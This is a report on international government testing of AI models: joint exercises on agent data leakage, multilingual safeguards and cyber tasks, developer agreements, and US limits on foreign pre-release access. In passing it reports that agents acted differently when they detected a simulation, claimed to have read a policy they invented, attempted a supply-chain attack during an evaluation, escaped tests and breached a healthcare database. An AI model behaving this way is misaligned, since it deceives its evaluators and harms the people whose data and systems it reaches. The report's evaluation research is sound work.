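These pass rates measure competence as well as safety. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks properly, sometimes because a tool was faulty. Translation made this worse, because an agent could be unable to finish if a name was changed in the task but not in the matching tool. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation. One invented personal data for a fake identity while advising that such simulations should be used responsibly, and it might have behaved differently in a real office.

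The evidence on language is weaker here than in the second exercise. About 40% of tasks passed in English, slightly above the overall rate, but English had the advantage only with Model A. With 156 tasks and one run per language, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks. South Korea's matched comparison is more informative. Of 239 pairs of English and Korean results, 50 passed only in English and 9 only in Korean. The Korean team thought the agents' behavior might partly explain the gap, since they tended to start the task directly in Korean but more often asked a question first in English.

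Two automated graders judged the agents this time, and Singapore left their verdicts off the main sheet that the human graders used. According to the UK AI Security Institute's July summary, *International joint testing exercise*, the automated graders disagreed with people on average about 23% and 28% of the time. When they erred, they were usually too lenient but sometimes too strict. Japan found that on one set of English data-leak tasks with planted instructions, people passed an agent 84% of the time and an automated grader passed it 28%.

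Several members did additional work. France tried a different model and rewrote the automated grader's instructions. South Korea varied Model A's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, and found no significant effect on safety. It also tested six other models and found that larger ones generally passed more often, with one exception in the fraud tasks. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's grading of the English results.

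### Agents that hack

Britain led the cybersecurity strand. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) lists the EU's AI Office as one of the three bodies that ran these tests, alongside Britain and Australia. They gave two open-source models, labelled E and F, the 40 Cybench puzzles and 79 easier ones from the Intercode benchmark. Each model had ten attempts at every puzzle and could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Although the United States was absent, the testers used a version of Cybench that CAISI had built.

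The teams changed one setting at a time to learn which settings affect scores. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. Rewording the instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference. A higher temperature reduced one model's success but not the other's. Seah and colleagues identify the affected model as E in the full report, while the July summary names F. The full report is probably right, because it includes the detailed results and a plausible explanation based on the models' other settings.

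Doubling the token limit to 5 million hardly helped. Model E hit the lower limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it used the extra tokens without getting closer to a solution. Model F usually gave up early. According to the summary, stronger models might make good use of a larger budget, so an institute should look for the point where extra tokens stop helping before setting a limit.

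Repeated attempts mattered more. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39, so a single attempt would have given a misleading result for about half the puzzles. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, which is useful for an institute with little computing power to know. The testers also found faults in the simulated computers in 13 to 40% of the tasks that the models failed, so the published scores may be somewhat low. South Korea, Canada and Kenya helped analyse the results.

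### Kenya's part

Kenya and Canada both contributed languages, grading and analysis, but as far as the published accounts show, neither ran the models in any of the three exercises. Canada is much richer than Kenya and has its own institute.

In the second exercise, Kenya's team studied the Kiswahili answers. Many mixed Kiswahili with English, and some were entirely in English. Others repeated the question or answered a different one. The two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories of harm, a much wider gap than in most languages. The team also found a model response that included part of a secret word alongside a refusal to reveal it.

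Checking the automated grading required people who could read the answers. One reply began "Samahani, siwezi", Swahili for "Sorry, I can't", but the automated grader recorded that the model had not refused. A government that used this grader without Swahili speakers to check it would have counted a working safeguard as missing. The grader also made the opposite mistake, and overall it marked more answers as refusals than the Kenyan graders did.

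For the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and the tools the agents needed for them. These tasks made up about 6% of the shared test set, and the agents attempted them in every language. The summary credits only two members, Kenya and France, with new tasks and tools.

Kenya then graded both agents in Kiswahili. Model A passed 50.6% of the tasks, slightly above its average across all languages, and Model B passed 19.9%, slightly below its own average. Model B refused none of the 29 malicious requests for sensitive information and matched the language of the task only 74% of the time. Model A agreed to share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had consented. Kenya's team wanted models to follow regional expectations about private data more closely.

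The two automated graders disagreed with Kenya's human graders about 38% and 42% of the time, well above the averages for all languages. Kenya recommended paying for more Swahili-speaking human graders and adapting the automated graders to Swahili.

Human grading was uneven as well. Kenya's team passed Model A on all 13 fraud tasks that contained a planted instruction and passed Model B on none. Japan's team, grading the Japanese versions of these tasks, passed one agent on three and the other on two. Language alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Agents sometimes ignored a planted instruction only because they took it for ordinary text, and the two teams may have graded such cases differently. The graders would need to agree on how to handle hard cases and mark some of the same answers before a developer or another government could rely on one country's grades.

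A government with a small team can also hire outside experts. Australia used researchers from its national science agency, a university and three private or non-profit groups for the second exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), and used the same five organisations again for the third.

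### Since July 2025

The Network has published no fourth exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a November paper that examined each member's role in the three exercises, found no later one. Members have worked on written guidance instead. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first guidance document in July, after a meeting in Seoul. The document is for outside evaluators and covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping proper records. France's institute wrote a companion piece for evaluators who are short of time, computing power or access. It advises them to identify first which decision a test will inform, and to start with a light test to see whether a longer one is worthwhile.

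The United States missed the third exercise but stayed in the Network. CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST described the consensus there as reflecting much of CAISI's own work.

Singapore and South Korea continued joint testing as a pair. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes how both institutes gave three unnamed models, one closed and two open-weight, the same 11 office and customer-service scenarios. The scenarios tested whether an agent would leak private data while doing ordinary work, without anyone trying to steal it. Each institute built its own test environment and ran every scenario ten times on each model, for 660 runs in all. An automated grader checked each run against 5 to 15 specific conditions, and people reviewed a tenth of the runs.

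| Model | Fully safe runs, Singapore | Fully safe runs, South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| A (larger, closed) | 57% | 35% |
| B (larger, open-weight) | 36% | 14% |
| C (smaller, open-weight) | 14% | 3% |

The institutes ranked the models in the same order but disagreed widely about how safe each one was. They attribute the difference to their set-ups, including the software that connects a model to its tools. In South Korea's runs, 82% of the safety checks on Model C never applied because the agent failed before it reached the risky step. Human reviewers disagreed with the automated grader on safety in 18% of the runs they reviewed at both institutes. In one run, an agent could not open the company's data-sharing policy but said it had read it, then made up a policy and followed that.

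*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the full study published in June, tested three agents on 12 tasks. None was both fully correct and fully safe on every task. An agent could finish its job and still read records it did not need or send them to the wrong person, so the two institutes recommend scoring competence and safety separately.

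### Was any of the models unreleased?

There is no evidence that any of the tested models was unreleased. Llama 3.1, Mistral Large, Gemma 2, Model B and the two models in the hacking strand were all open-weight. The least certain case is Model A in the third exercise, which was closed and unnamed. Seah and colleagues cite its developer's statement about the languages it supports, and South Korea was able to run its own tests on it at eleven temperature settings. Both facts are consistent with a commercial product already on sale. The larger closed model in the Singaporean and Korean study is also unnamed, and neither institute described it as unreleased.

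The joint exercises therefore set no precedent for early access. They do demonstrate shared methods and skill. Singapore can organise a test across nine countries, South Korea can build an independent test environment, and Kenya can find errors that an automated grader misses. A developer could use that record to judge whether a team would produce useful findings, but would learn much less about whether the team could keep a secret. The members worked mostly with public benchmarks and models, and they posted the data from the second exercise online for anyone to use.

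## What have developers offered other governments?

The Network's joint exercises gave members no known chance to test an unreleased model, so a government that wants to test one has to ask a developer. Since October 2025 the governments of Japan, Australia, South Korea and Singapore have signed agreements covering AI safety with American developers. The table lists what the signed texts, official summaries and press accounts mention.

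| Government | Company | Signed | Information and methods | Joint testing | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (safety institute) | Anthropic | 29 October 2025 | Evaluation methods, best practices, trends | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Australia (industry department) | Anthropic | 1 April 2026 | Technical exchanges, academic research | In Anthropic's announcement, not in the signed text | Not mentioned |
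| South Korea (science ministry) | Google DeepMind | April 2026 | Safety frameworks, test methods | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Japan (safety institute) | OpenAI | 29 May 2026 | Evaluation, benchmarks, cybersecurity | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Singapore (technology regulator) | Microsoft | 12 June 2026 | Best practices, governance frameworks | Joint work on test methods | Access to "frontier" models to be explored |
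| South Korea (safety institute) | OpenAI | 17 June 2026 | Methods and benchmarks for high-risk fields | Korean-language tests | Not mentioned |
| South Korea (science ministry) | Anthropic | 18 June 2026 | Cyber threats | Korean-language tests, attacks on AI agents | Not mentioned |
| Singapore (digital ministry) | Anthropic | 14 October 2026 | Technical exchanges, incident response | Evaluation of models | No priority access, according to Anthropic |

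The agreements mostly let specialists on both sides discuss how to test a model. A government can learn a lot that way without the developer handing over anything unreleased. None of the accounts above includes anything like the American memoranda of 2024, which set up a framework for the US institute to receive major new models before release. Nor do they mention restricted models for cyber defence, which companies have supplied separately.

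### What Australia signed

The Australian Government (2026) published its full memorandum with Anthropic. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it on 1 April 2026. Two clauses deal with safety. In the first, the parties intend "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies including Australia's AI Safety Institute, to reach a shared understanding of emerging capabilities and risks. In the second, Anthropic will explore a larger presence in Australia and joint work with universities, including on safety research. Most of the other clauses concern productivity, energy, data centres, startups and the civil service. No clause covers joint tests or unreleased models. The memorandum has no legal effect and commits neither side to any later arrangement.

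Anthropic (2026) went further than the memorandum in its announcement, saying it would share its findings on new capabilities and risks and "participate in joint safety and security evaluations". Ayres kept closer to the memorandum, saying the company intended to work with the institute to understand cutting-edge capabilities. The difference has little legal importance, since neither the memorandum nor the announcement binds Anthropic. It could matter in a later negotiation, because Australian officials have a signed clause on technical exchanges but only a company web page on joint tests. The web page also does not specify whether the tests would cover new models or products already on sale.

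Under freedom of information law, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) has released a heavily redacted copy of its briefing for the ministers who met Amodei that day. Officials compared the memorandum to a "head agreement", under which departments might later negotiate detailed arrangements with Anthropic, for instance on AI safety. The government's first listed aim was to encourage Anthropic to invest and operate in Australia. None of the aims in the unredacted text concerns testing a model before release.

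Australia also had no finished institute to do such testing. On 25 May, the day it signed a separate memorandum with Britain on AI safety, the Australian Government (2026) described its institute as "currently being established". The memorandum with Britain covers sharing information on emerging capabilities and good testing practice. Australia might therefore learn some of what AISI finds in unreleased models, but only if AISI's unpublished terms with developers allow it to share those findings.

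### Has Japan had early access?

Anthropic may also have given Japan early access to its models. In its Australian announcement, the company wrote that its commitment to Australia mirrors its arrangements with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan. It credited "early access and technical information sharing" under those arrangements with helping governments judge for themselves how frontier AI is developing. Taken literally, this means that Japan has had early access. But Anthropic named no model, date or finding for Japan, and its statement would also be roughly true if the Americans and British had received early access and the Japanese only information.

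The documents from the time of the Japanese agreement fit that looser meaning better. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), a notice of the signing with an English summary, gives the purpose as advancing the science of evaluation. The two sides agreed to share information and best practices on methods "for companies to evaluate" their models' capabilities, limits and risks, a phrase that makes the companies the evaluators. The summary also provides for continuing talks on trends and work on tools and benchmarks that other countries could use.

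When Anthropic opened its Tokyo office that week, it described its agreement with Japan as collaboration on evaluation methods and on monitoring trends. But for the United States and Britain, it cited a joint evaluation of a model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) is dated 31 March 2026, the same day as Anthropic's Australian announcement. It describes the year's work on guides, technical standards, a free evaluation tool and the Network's exercises over many pages. It covers the Anthropic agreement in two sentences and mentions no test of an unreleased model. The institute had about 30 staff, some of them part-time, and estimated that AISI had about 200 and CAISI about 60. A government plan from December 2025 called for technical evaluation of AI models and for roughly doubling the institute's staff immediately.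 The institute lists in-house evaluation capability among the things it still has to develop.

The most likely explanation, though this is an inference, is that Anthropic combined three different arrangements in one sentence. An early test in Japan is still possible, since a developer might ask an institute not to disclose it. But unless Anthropic or the institute names a model, other governments have little basis for citing Japan as a precedent.

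Japan's later agreement with OpenAI is, if anything, more tentative. According to the summary in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026), the two sides will "explore opportunities for cooperation" on evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity, and exchange views on safety in particular industries. The summary does not mention access to any models.

### South Korea's three partners

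South Korea made agreements with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in less than three months, and these include the most specific plans for joint testing. 이 (2026) compared the three agreements in the ZDNet Korea article *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*. The Korean institute is using the science ministry's April memorandum with Google DeepMind as a basis for discussing safety frameworks and test methods. With OpenAI, it plans joint tests of safety and of hallucination, models' tendency to make things up, using a Korean-language dataset it built.

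The Anthropic agreement covers red-teaming of AI agents, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and Korean-language tests of how people might misuse the models. The two sides also plan to look for AI-related weaknesses in each industry and to share information on cyber threats quickly, according to *과기정통부-앤트로픽, AI 안전·사이버 보안 업무협약 체결* (박, 2026). The agreement followed a February meeting between Amodei and South Korea's deputy prime minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, at the AI summit in India.

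The Korean institute can do all of this with models already on the market. In describing the agreement, Anthropic mentions evaluating model safety in Korean with the institute, but does not say which versions the institute would receive. The company will also give up to 60 researchers linked to a four-university consortium access to Claude for work that includes safety and model evaluation. This may help build Korean expertise, but Anthropic did not describe these models as unreleased either.

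IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) reported that the Korean science ministry called South Korea the fourth country to form such a partnership with OpenAI, after the United States, Britain and Japan. These partnerships differ greatly. OpenAI has let the American and British institutes attack unreleased models and safeguards, while it has agreed to exchange views with the Japanese institute. The Korean agreement looks closer to the Japanese one, with language testing added. It may still expand, since the Korean institute and OpenAI planned a working-level meeting to settle the details.

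South Korea wants some information from OpenAI for its own regulation. Its AI law places transparency duties on models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and officials need developers' help to check how many operations a model used (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*). No model has yet fallen under these duties. Knowing the number of operations would help a regulator decide which rules apply, but it would not reveal what the model can do.

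The institute's publication policy gives developers a good deal of control over what outsiders learn. The institute evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026 but published little more than their names and the subjects of the tests. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, said that in future it would publish as much as possible unless the company refused, and that it might conceal some models' names on request. This gives developers some protection if a result is embarrassing, but it also gives the Korean public less assurance of hearing about it.

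### Singapore and the limits of a good record

Singapore has sought partnerships with developers more widely than any of the other governments. In May 2026 its Ministry of Digital Development and Information signed an agreement with OpenAI, in which the company committed more than S$300 million to applied AI, training and wider use of its products. The ministry expanded its partnership with Google at about the same time, according to EDB, the country's economic development agency. These agreements are mainly about building and using AI.

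The Microsoft agreement deals more directly with access. Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, reported that Microsoft and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's technology regulator, would develop ways of testing models, including how safely they work in different languages. They would also explore ways for Singapore to gain access to frontier models for safety testing. Agreeing to explore access does not commit Microsoft to providing it, and the report does not specify whether the models would be unreleased.

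Microsoft may also be the wrong company to ask for early access to the most capable models. IMDA acknowledged that Microsoft is not a leading developer in the way that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are, though it has a model of its own and sells access to many others, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, through its cloud service. Reselling other developers' finished models presumably doesn't give Microsoft the right to show a foreign government their unreleased ones. Microsoft could offer Singapore early versions of its own models, which would set a precedent even if those models are not the most capable. It had already signed agreements with AISI and CAISI that Lee calls similar, and the CAISI agreement does cover testing before release.

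Anthropic has given the clearest answer of any developer. On 14 October 2026 it opened an office in Singapore and signed a memorandum with the country's digital ministry. The company pledged technical exchanges with the government to evaluate its models for safety and security, and the agreement also covers incident response (CNA, *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*, 2026). At a press conference that day, Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific region, was asked about recent calls by Singapore's leaders for a global body to govern AI and for faster reporting of cyber incidents. He replied that Singapore does not receive priority access to unreleased Anthropic models (Koh, *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety*, 2026). He added that any organisation, in Singapore or elsewhere, could apply to join the company's cyberverification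 programme.

The answer is striking because Singapore has almost everything that a government might expect to help:

- Its institute helped to lead all three of the Network's joint exercises.
- Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, invested in Anthropic in 2025 and led a US$30 billion funding round in February 2026.
- More than 1,500 officers at its government technology agency use Anthropic's coding tool.
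- By Anthropic's own measure, the country ranks second of 121 in use of Claude for its population.

At the same event, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann praised Singapore's long investment in model testing and said that "nobody really knows" exactly what a new model can do when the company trains it. This uncertainty is the usual argument for giving outside testers early access. Evidence from October 2026 suggests that testing skill, investment and customer spending had not been enough, even together, to secure priority access from Anthropic.

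Sellitto's statement describes one company's practice at one moment, and Koh paraphrased it, so the exact words may have been more qualified. It leaves open whether Singapore had asked for early access, and Sellitto gave no reason for the practice. Anthropic may have been unwilling, or cautious about Washington, which had asked developers only weeks earlier to hold models back even from Britain.

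### Mythos models for cyber defence

Some foreign organisations have received, or expect to receive, models that the public cannot use. Developers supply them for cyber defence, mostly to banks and industrial companies.

The practice spread after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws across all major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic withheld the model from public release and gave a group of firms access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. IMDA approved of the method, and told Lee that earlier access would let trusted partners "strengthen defences against AI-enabled exploitation". This is an argument for early use, and a government could accept it without testing the model.

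In May 2026, three Japanese banks could expect a powerful restricted model from OpenAI, while the public institute responsible for evaluating AI in Japan had no published promise of one. The institute signed its agreement to exchange views with OpenAI on 29 May. The same day, Jiji Press' *Japan’s 3 Megabanks to Gain Access to OpenAI’s New AI Model* (2026) reported that MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation and Mizuho Bank expected to receive a new OpenAI model with abilities believed to be similar to those of Mythos. The banks planned to strengthen their defences with it and hoped to obtain Mythos as well. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI deepens Japan footprint with Hitachi deal* reported that Hitachi, which runs 15,000 systems that support Japan's essential infrastructure, will also use OpenAI models to find weaknesses and test repairs.

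The same distinction applies in South Korea. A Korean bank or telecoms company that receives a Mythos model may tell the government about flaws it finds in its own systems, but it has no mandate to evaluate the model. Anthropic says its agreement with Seoul covers exchanging information on cyber threats, but its account does not mention Mythos. Supplying a Mythos model to a Korean company would therefore not, on its own, give the Korean institute anything to examine.

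The European Union has come closest to official testing of a restricted model, one that ordinary customers cannot buy. In September 2026 the European Commission confirmed that Anthropic had given the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Claude Mythos 5. ENISA would evaluate the model's cyber capabilities and defences, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026).

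However, ENISA's access came too late to influence Mythos 5's first deployment. In June, the US government had already allowed Anthropic to supply the model to more than 100 American companies and institutions (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). ENISA's findings could still help Europe prepare, or persuade Anthropic to change the model's safeguards, but Anthropic had also moved on to a newer version. A day before the ENISA report, Kelly (2026) wrote in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the company had for the first time left AISI, the most experienced foreign tester, out of the pre-release evaluation of one of its models. Access to a restricted model therefore does not guarantee that a state will see its successor before launch.

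### What a developer gains

Anthropic has signed agreements with governments as it expanded into their markets. It opened its Tokyo office in the week it signed with Japan, and was preparing one in Sydney when it signed with Australia. In Seoul, the memorandum came a day after the office opened, and in Singapore, the company announced the agreement and the office at the same event. The timing suggests that the same visits and meetings serve both safety cooperation and commercial expansion, and that an agreement with the government helps introduce the company to a new market, though Anthropic has not said that it signs safety agreements to sell more software.

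That market is large, and by October 2025 Anthropic's annualised revenue in the Asia-Pacific region had grown more than tenfold in a year. Its customers include Rakuten and Panasonic in Japan, Commonwealth Bank in Australia and DBS Bank in Singapore. In South Korea, the internet company NAVER has given Claude Code to all its engineers, and Samsung's technology arm is introducing Claude across Samsung Electronics. A government's willingness to work with Anthropic on safety may reassure such companies, though nobody has published evidence that it affects their purchases. The Australian memorandum expressly gives Anthropic no advantage in government procurement.

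A developer can also gain the chance to give its views on policy. The Australian industry department consulted Anthropic while drafting its expectations for data-centre developers, released on 23 March 2026. Nine days later Anthropic signed a memorandum supporting those expectations and committing to align its Australian operations with them. According to the ministers' briefing, cheap renewable energy attracts Anthropic to Australia, and the United States was the only country where the company was building its own data centres. Australia had land and power to offer, and both sides treated safety as one part of a wider relationship.

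Foreign institutes can also supply expertise that the company lacks. In its exercises, the Network found that safeguards could be much weaker in Japanese or Korean than in English, and that automated graders missed many failures that native speakers caught. A developer selling to Korean banks would want such findings, but it can get most of them by letting the Korean institute test a product already on sale, and can then fix the problems in an update. Language expertise therefore gives a company a good reason to cooperate, but less reason to do so before launch. The argument for early testing is stronger where a failure in one language would expose something dangerous, such as help with a biological weapon.

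Developers may also gain goodwill from governments, though its value is harder to estimate. By October 2026 several governments had reason to be angry with developers. Koh describes a series of incidents in which AI agents had escaped from tests, and an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian healthcare database. In Singapore, Sellitto promised that Anthropic would share information on cyber incidents as quickly as it responsibly could. A company that already works with an institute can explain an incident to people who understand the technology, and may hope for a calmer response from their ministers.

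### What a developer risks

Developers can get nearly all of these gains without lending anyone an unreleased model, and lending one sharply increases the risks. This is an inference from the terms, but it would explain why developers sign far more agreements on methods than on early access.

The most obvious danger is a leak, because every additional testing team adds people, computers and passwords that an attacker could target. Restricted release has already proved hard to enforce. Lee's article links to a Bloomberg News report that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos. That incident may not have involved any government, but a developer might still conclude that it should secure the model with its existing partners before adding new ones.

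The Japanese institute, which calls itself a "virtual organization", acknowledges in its report the difficulty of working with 12 ministries and agencies and five research bodies under different information-management policies. Even if those policies are all sound, a company lending a secret model would want to know exactly who could see it and whose rules applied. AISI has a simpler structure inside a single department. Japan could solve the problem for a particular test by putting a few staff and machines under one set of rules.

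Trade secrets are a related concern in countries with their own AI ambitions. The Korean institute belongs to a research body under the science ministry, which is also running a project to develop Korean foundation models. According to 이, some in the industry think the institute was slow to publish its results partly because they would reveal how far Korean models trail foreign ones. OpenAI or Google might hesitate to show details of an unfinished model to a body whose parent ministry is supporting competitors, though there is no evidence that the institute has misused a foreign company's information.

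Early testing can also produce a serious finding days before release, and the developer then has to delay the product or explain why it did not. Holding technical exchanges with the newcomer after launch can avoid that choice and spare the developer's staff at a busy time.

Precedent may be the largest deterrent, because other governments may expect whatever one of them is given. Governments evidently compare what they receive. Anthropic itself said its agreement with Australia mirrored earlier ones, and the Korean ministry counted the countries ahead of Korea in OpenAI's list. If Anthropic gave Singapore an unreleased model, Japan, Australia and South Korea, which all signed with the company earlier, could reasonably ask for the same. Anthropic would then have to admit them, which requires extra security and staff, or explain to a friendly government with a growing market why it trusted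 a neighbour more, so refusing priority access to all of them is easier to defend.

A large market gives a government some leverage with developers. Kenya has useful language expertise, but it cannot offer a developer as many customers as South Korea or as much investment capital as Singapore. If companies choose government partners partly for commercial reasons, the states that most need outside help to evaluate models may be among the last to receive an offer.

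## Can a developer's home government block foreign testing?

A developer's home government can block foreign testing, and the United States did so twice in 2026. In June the Trump administration made Anthropic cut off foreign users of two models. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Both measures were brief, but the second interrupted testing by AISI, the US government's closest partner in this work. Anthropic gave no reason in October for denying Singapore priority access, and the two earlier measures are the main grounds for suspecting that the US government's wishes influenced the decision.

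### Executive Order 14409: who sees a model first

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals with models that have advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting several officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy in the White House, and the head of CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency. The tests behind the decision are classified, so a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, tells developers to expect to have to ask the government whether a model qualifies. A foreign institute would find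 it even harder to learn this. A model that was outstanding at biology but ordinary at hacking would fall outside the framework, however dangerous it was.

The Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) lead the work. They must consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. CAISI is the American member of the Network and the usual contact for other safety institutes, but its role here is at most advisory. A country whose intelligence service already works closely with the NSA, as Britain's does, can also seek access through the NSA.

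The order invites developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release a covered model to "other trusted partners". This period therefore comes before the first release to partners, which may happen well before the public launch or on the same day. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered the government three days would still be following the order's wording.

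The order leaves open whether a foreign safety institute could be one of those partners. It doesn't define the term, as Latham & Watkins point out, and nothing in it excludes foreigners. But its wording seems to favour American organisations. Developers may work with the government to choose partners who will "strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure", and the order's examples of infrastructure operators that need help are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It never mentions allies or foreign governments. The Congressional Research Service also uses critical infrastructure companies as its example of a trusted partner. The White House's unpublished August framework may settle the question.

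Suppose a foreign institute did qualify, and a developer gave a model to the NSA on 1 March, opened it to partners on 31 March and sold it to the public from 14 April. The institute would have two weeks to test the model before its public release, about half of the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. If the developer skipped the partner stage and released the model publicly on 31 March, the institute would have no time to test it before release, even though no official had refused it access.

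The order also applies confidentiality and nondisclosure rules to the government's own access. These rules protect developers, but they could stop an American agency from sharing its findings with an ally without the developer's consent. Britain would then be worse off than in 2024, when the American and British institutes tested models together and shared results. A state that hoped to learn about new models from the American government instead of testing them could lose its only way of learning about them.

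The framework is voluntary on paper. One clause rules out reading the section on frontier models as authority for a mandatory licence or permit. But that clause applies only to that section, and another clause preserves any powers Congress has already given the agencies.

### The June ban on foreign users

That same month, the administration imposed temporary export restrictions on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 that cut off foreign users, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Bloomberg, as cited in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), described a block on releasing Anthropic's latest models to any foreign national.

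The Congressional Research Service says the measure required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model "showing advanced cyber capabilities". That description is the closest its account comes to giving a reason, and the account does not name the legal authority. American export rules normally work through licences from the Commerce Department, and in most cases they already treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A ban based on nationality would fit that system, but this is an inference from press descriptions of the measure.

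An online service can't easily apply a ban of this kind. A company can usually tell which country a customer is in, but it rarely knows the customer's nationality, and many of its American customers employ foreigners. A company that must exclude every foreign national may have to switch a model off for everyone until it can check users' nationalities. This would explain why the Congressional Research Service describes a suspension of access while the press describes a ban on foreigners.

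Washington eased the restrictions in stages, letting Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some American organisations in June and lifting the controls on Fable 5 in July. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could test Mythos 5 while Anthropic was still limiting it to selected American organisations. AISI later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply-chain attack during the cyber evaluation that went wrong, so it had the model by 28 July, the day its security team noticed the problem. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, after months of talks.

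The treatment of Fable 5 may be the more worrying part for states without a frontier developer. These states can usually still test a model once it is on sale, and several have based their plans with developers on this. In June, a foreign institute could not count on even that. Export control systems can exempt close allies, but a rule against any foreign national applies equally to a tester in Canberra and one in Beijing, so each government has to ask for an exception.

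### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders, without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations got access. Anthropic said in its announcement, which Stan quotes, that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners.

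That last remark suggests that Washington had some say over who received the model. British officials thought so too and saw Anthropic as falling into line with the administration, according to The Next Web. But Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision, and around the same time OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. If a general policy against British testing already existed, OpenAI either had permission or did not follow it.

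The next launches came on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to Kelly. President Trump met Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations that day. Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, so the request is better documented than most of this story. A senior American official told Politico that the developers were American and that the administration had treated all earlier frontier models the same way.

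AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier seems to contradict what the official said. The two are consistent if the policy was always that American agencies test first and AISI second, and if the American review of Astra finished in time. In that case, what changed in September was how strictly the White House enforced that order. But testing second is of little use if the developer launches as soon as the first tester finishes. As far as public accounts show, the request set no deadline for the American agencies and did not ask companies to delay a launch until AISI had tested the model.

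Some accounts call the request an order. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing models, while a Reuters report in The Straits Times said it had "requested" this. Politico's and Bloomberg's reporting is closer to the Reuters version. The difference may have been small in practice, because the same government had forced Anthropic to suspend a model three months earlier. In July, the Congressional Research Service had suggested that Congress consider how that episode might affect companies' compliance with the voluntary scheme.

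### Did British testing resume?

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Butcher relayed that access had returned for unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The White House neither announced nor explained the change. Reuters interpreted it as part of a softer line on safety, since Trump's AI task force had said two days earlier that developers must report security incidents. Narayan's lobbying explains the change equally well, and both explanations may be true.

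Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days as lost, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The real gap was probably longer, because the White House must have made its request before Politico learned of it, and Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without a British test 40 days before the reported reversal.

Testing of OpenAI's models resumed, since the pre-release test of GPT-6.2 Astra that Constantin describes took place a month after the Telegraph's report. There is no such evidence for the other two developers. The Zero Energy results that AISI published in December covered only OpenAI models, so they don't show whether Anthropic had started sharing again.

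| Model | Launch in 2026 | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | About the start of September | Tested before public release |
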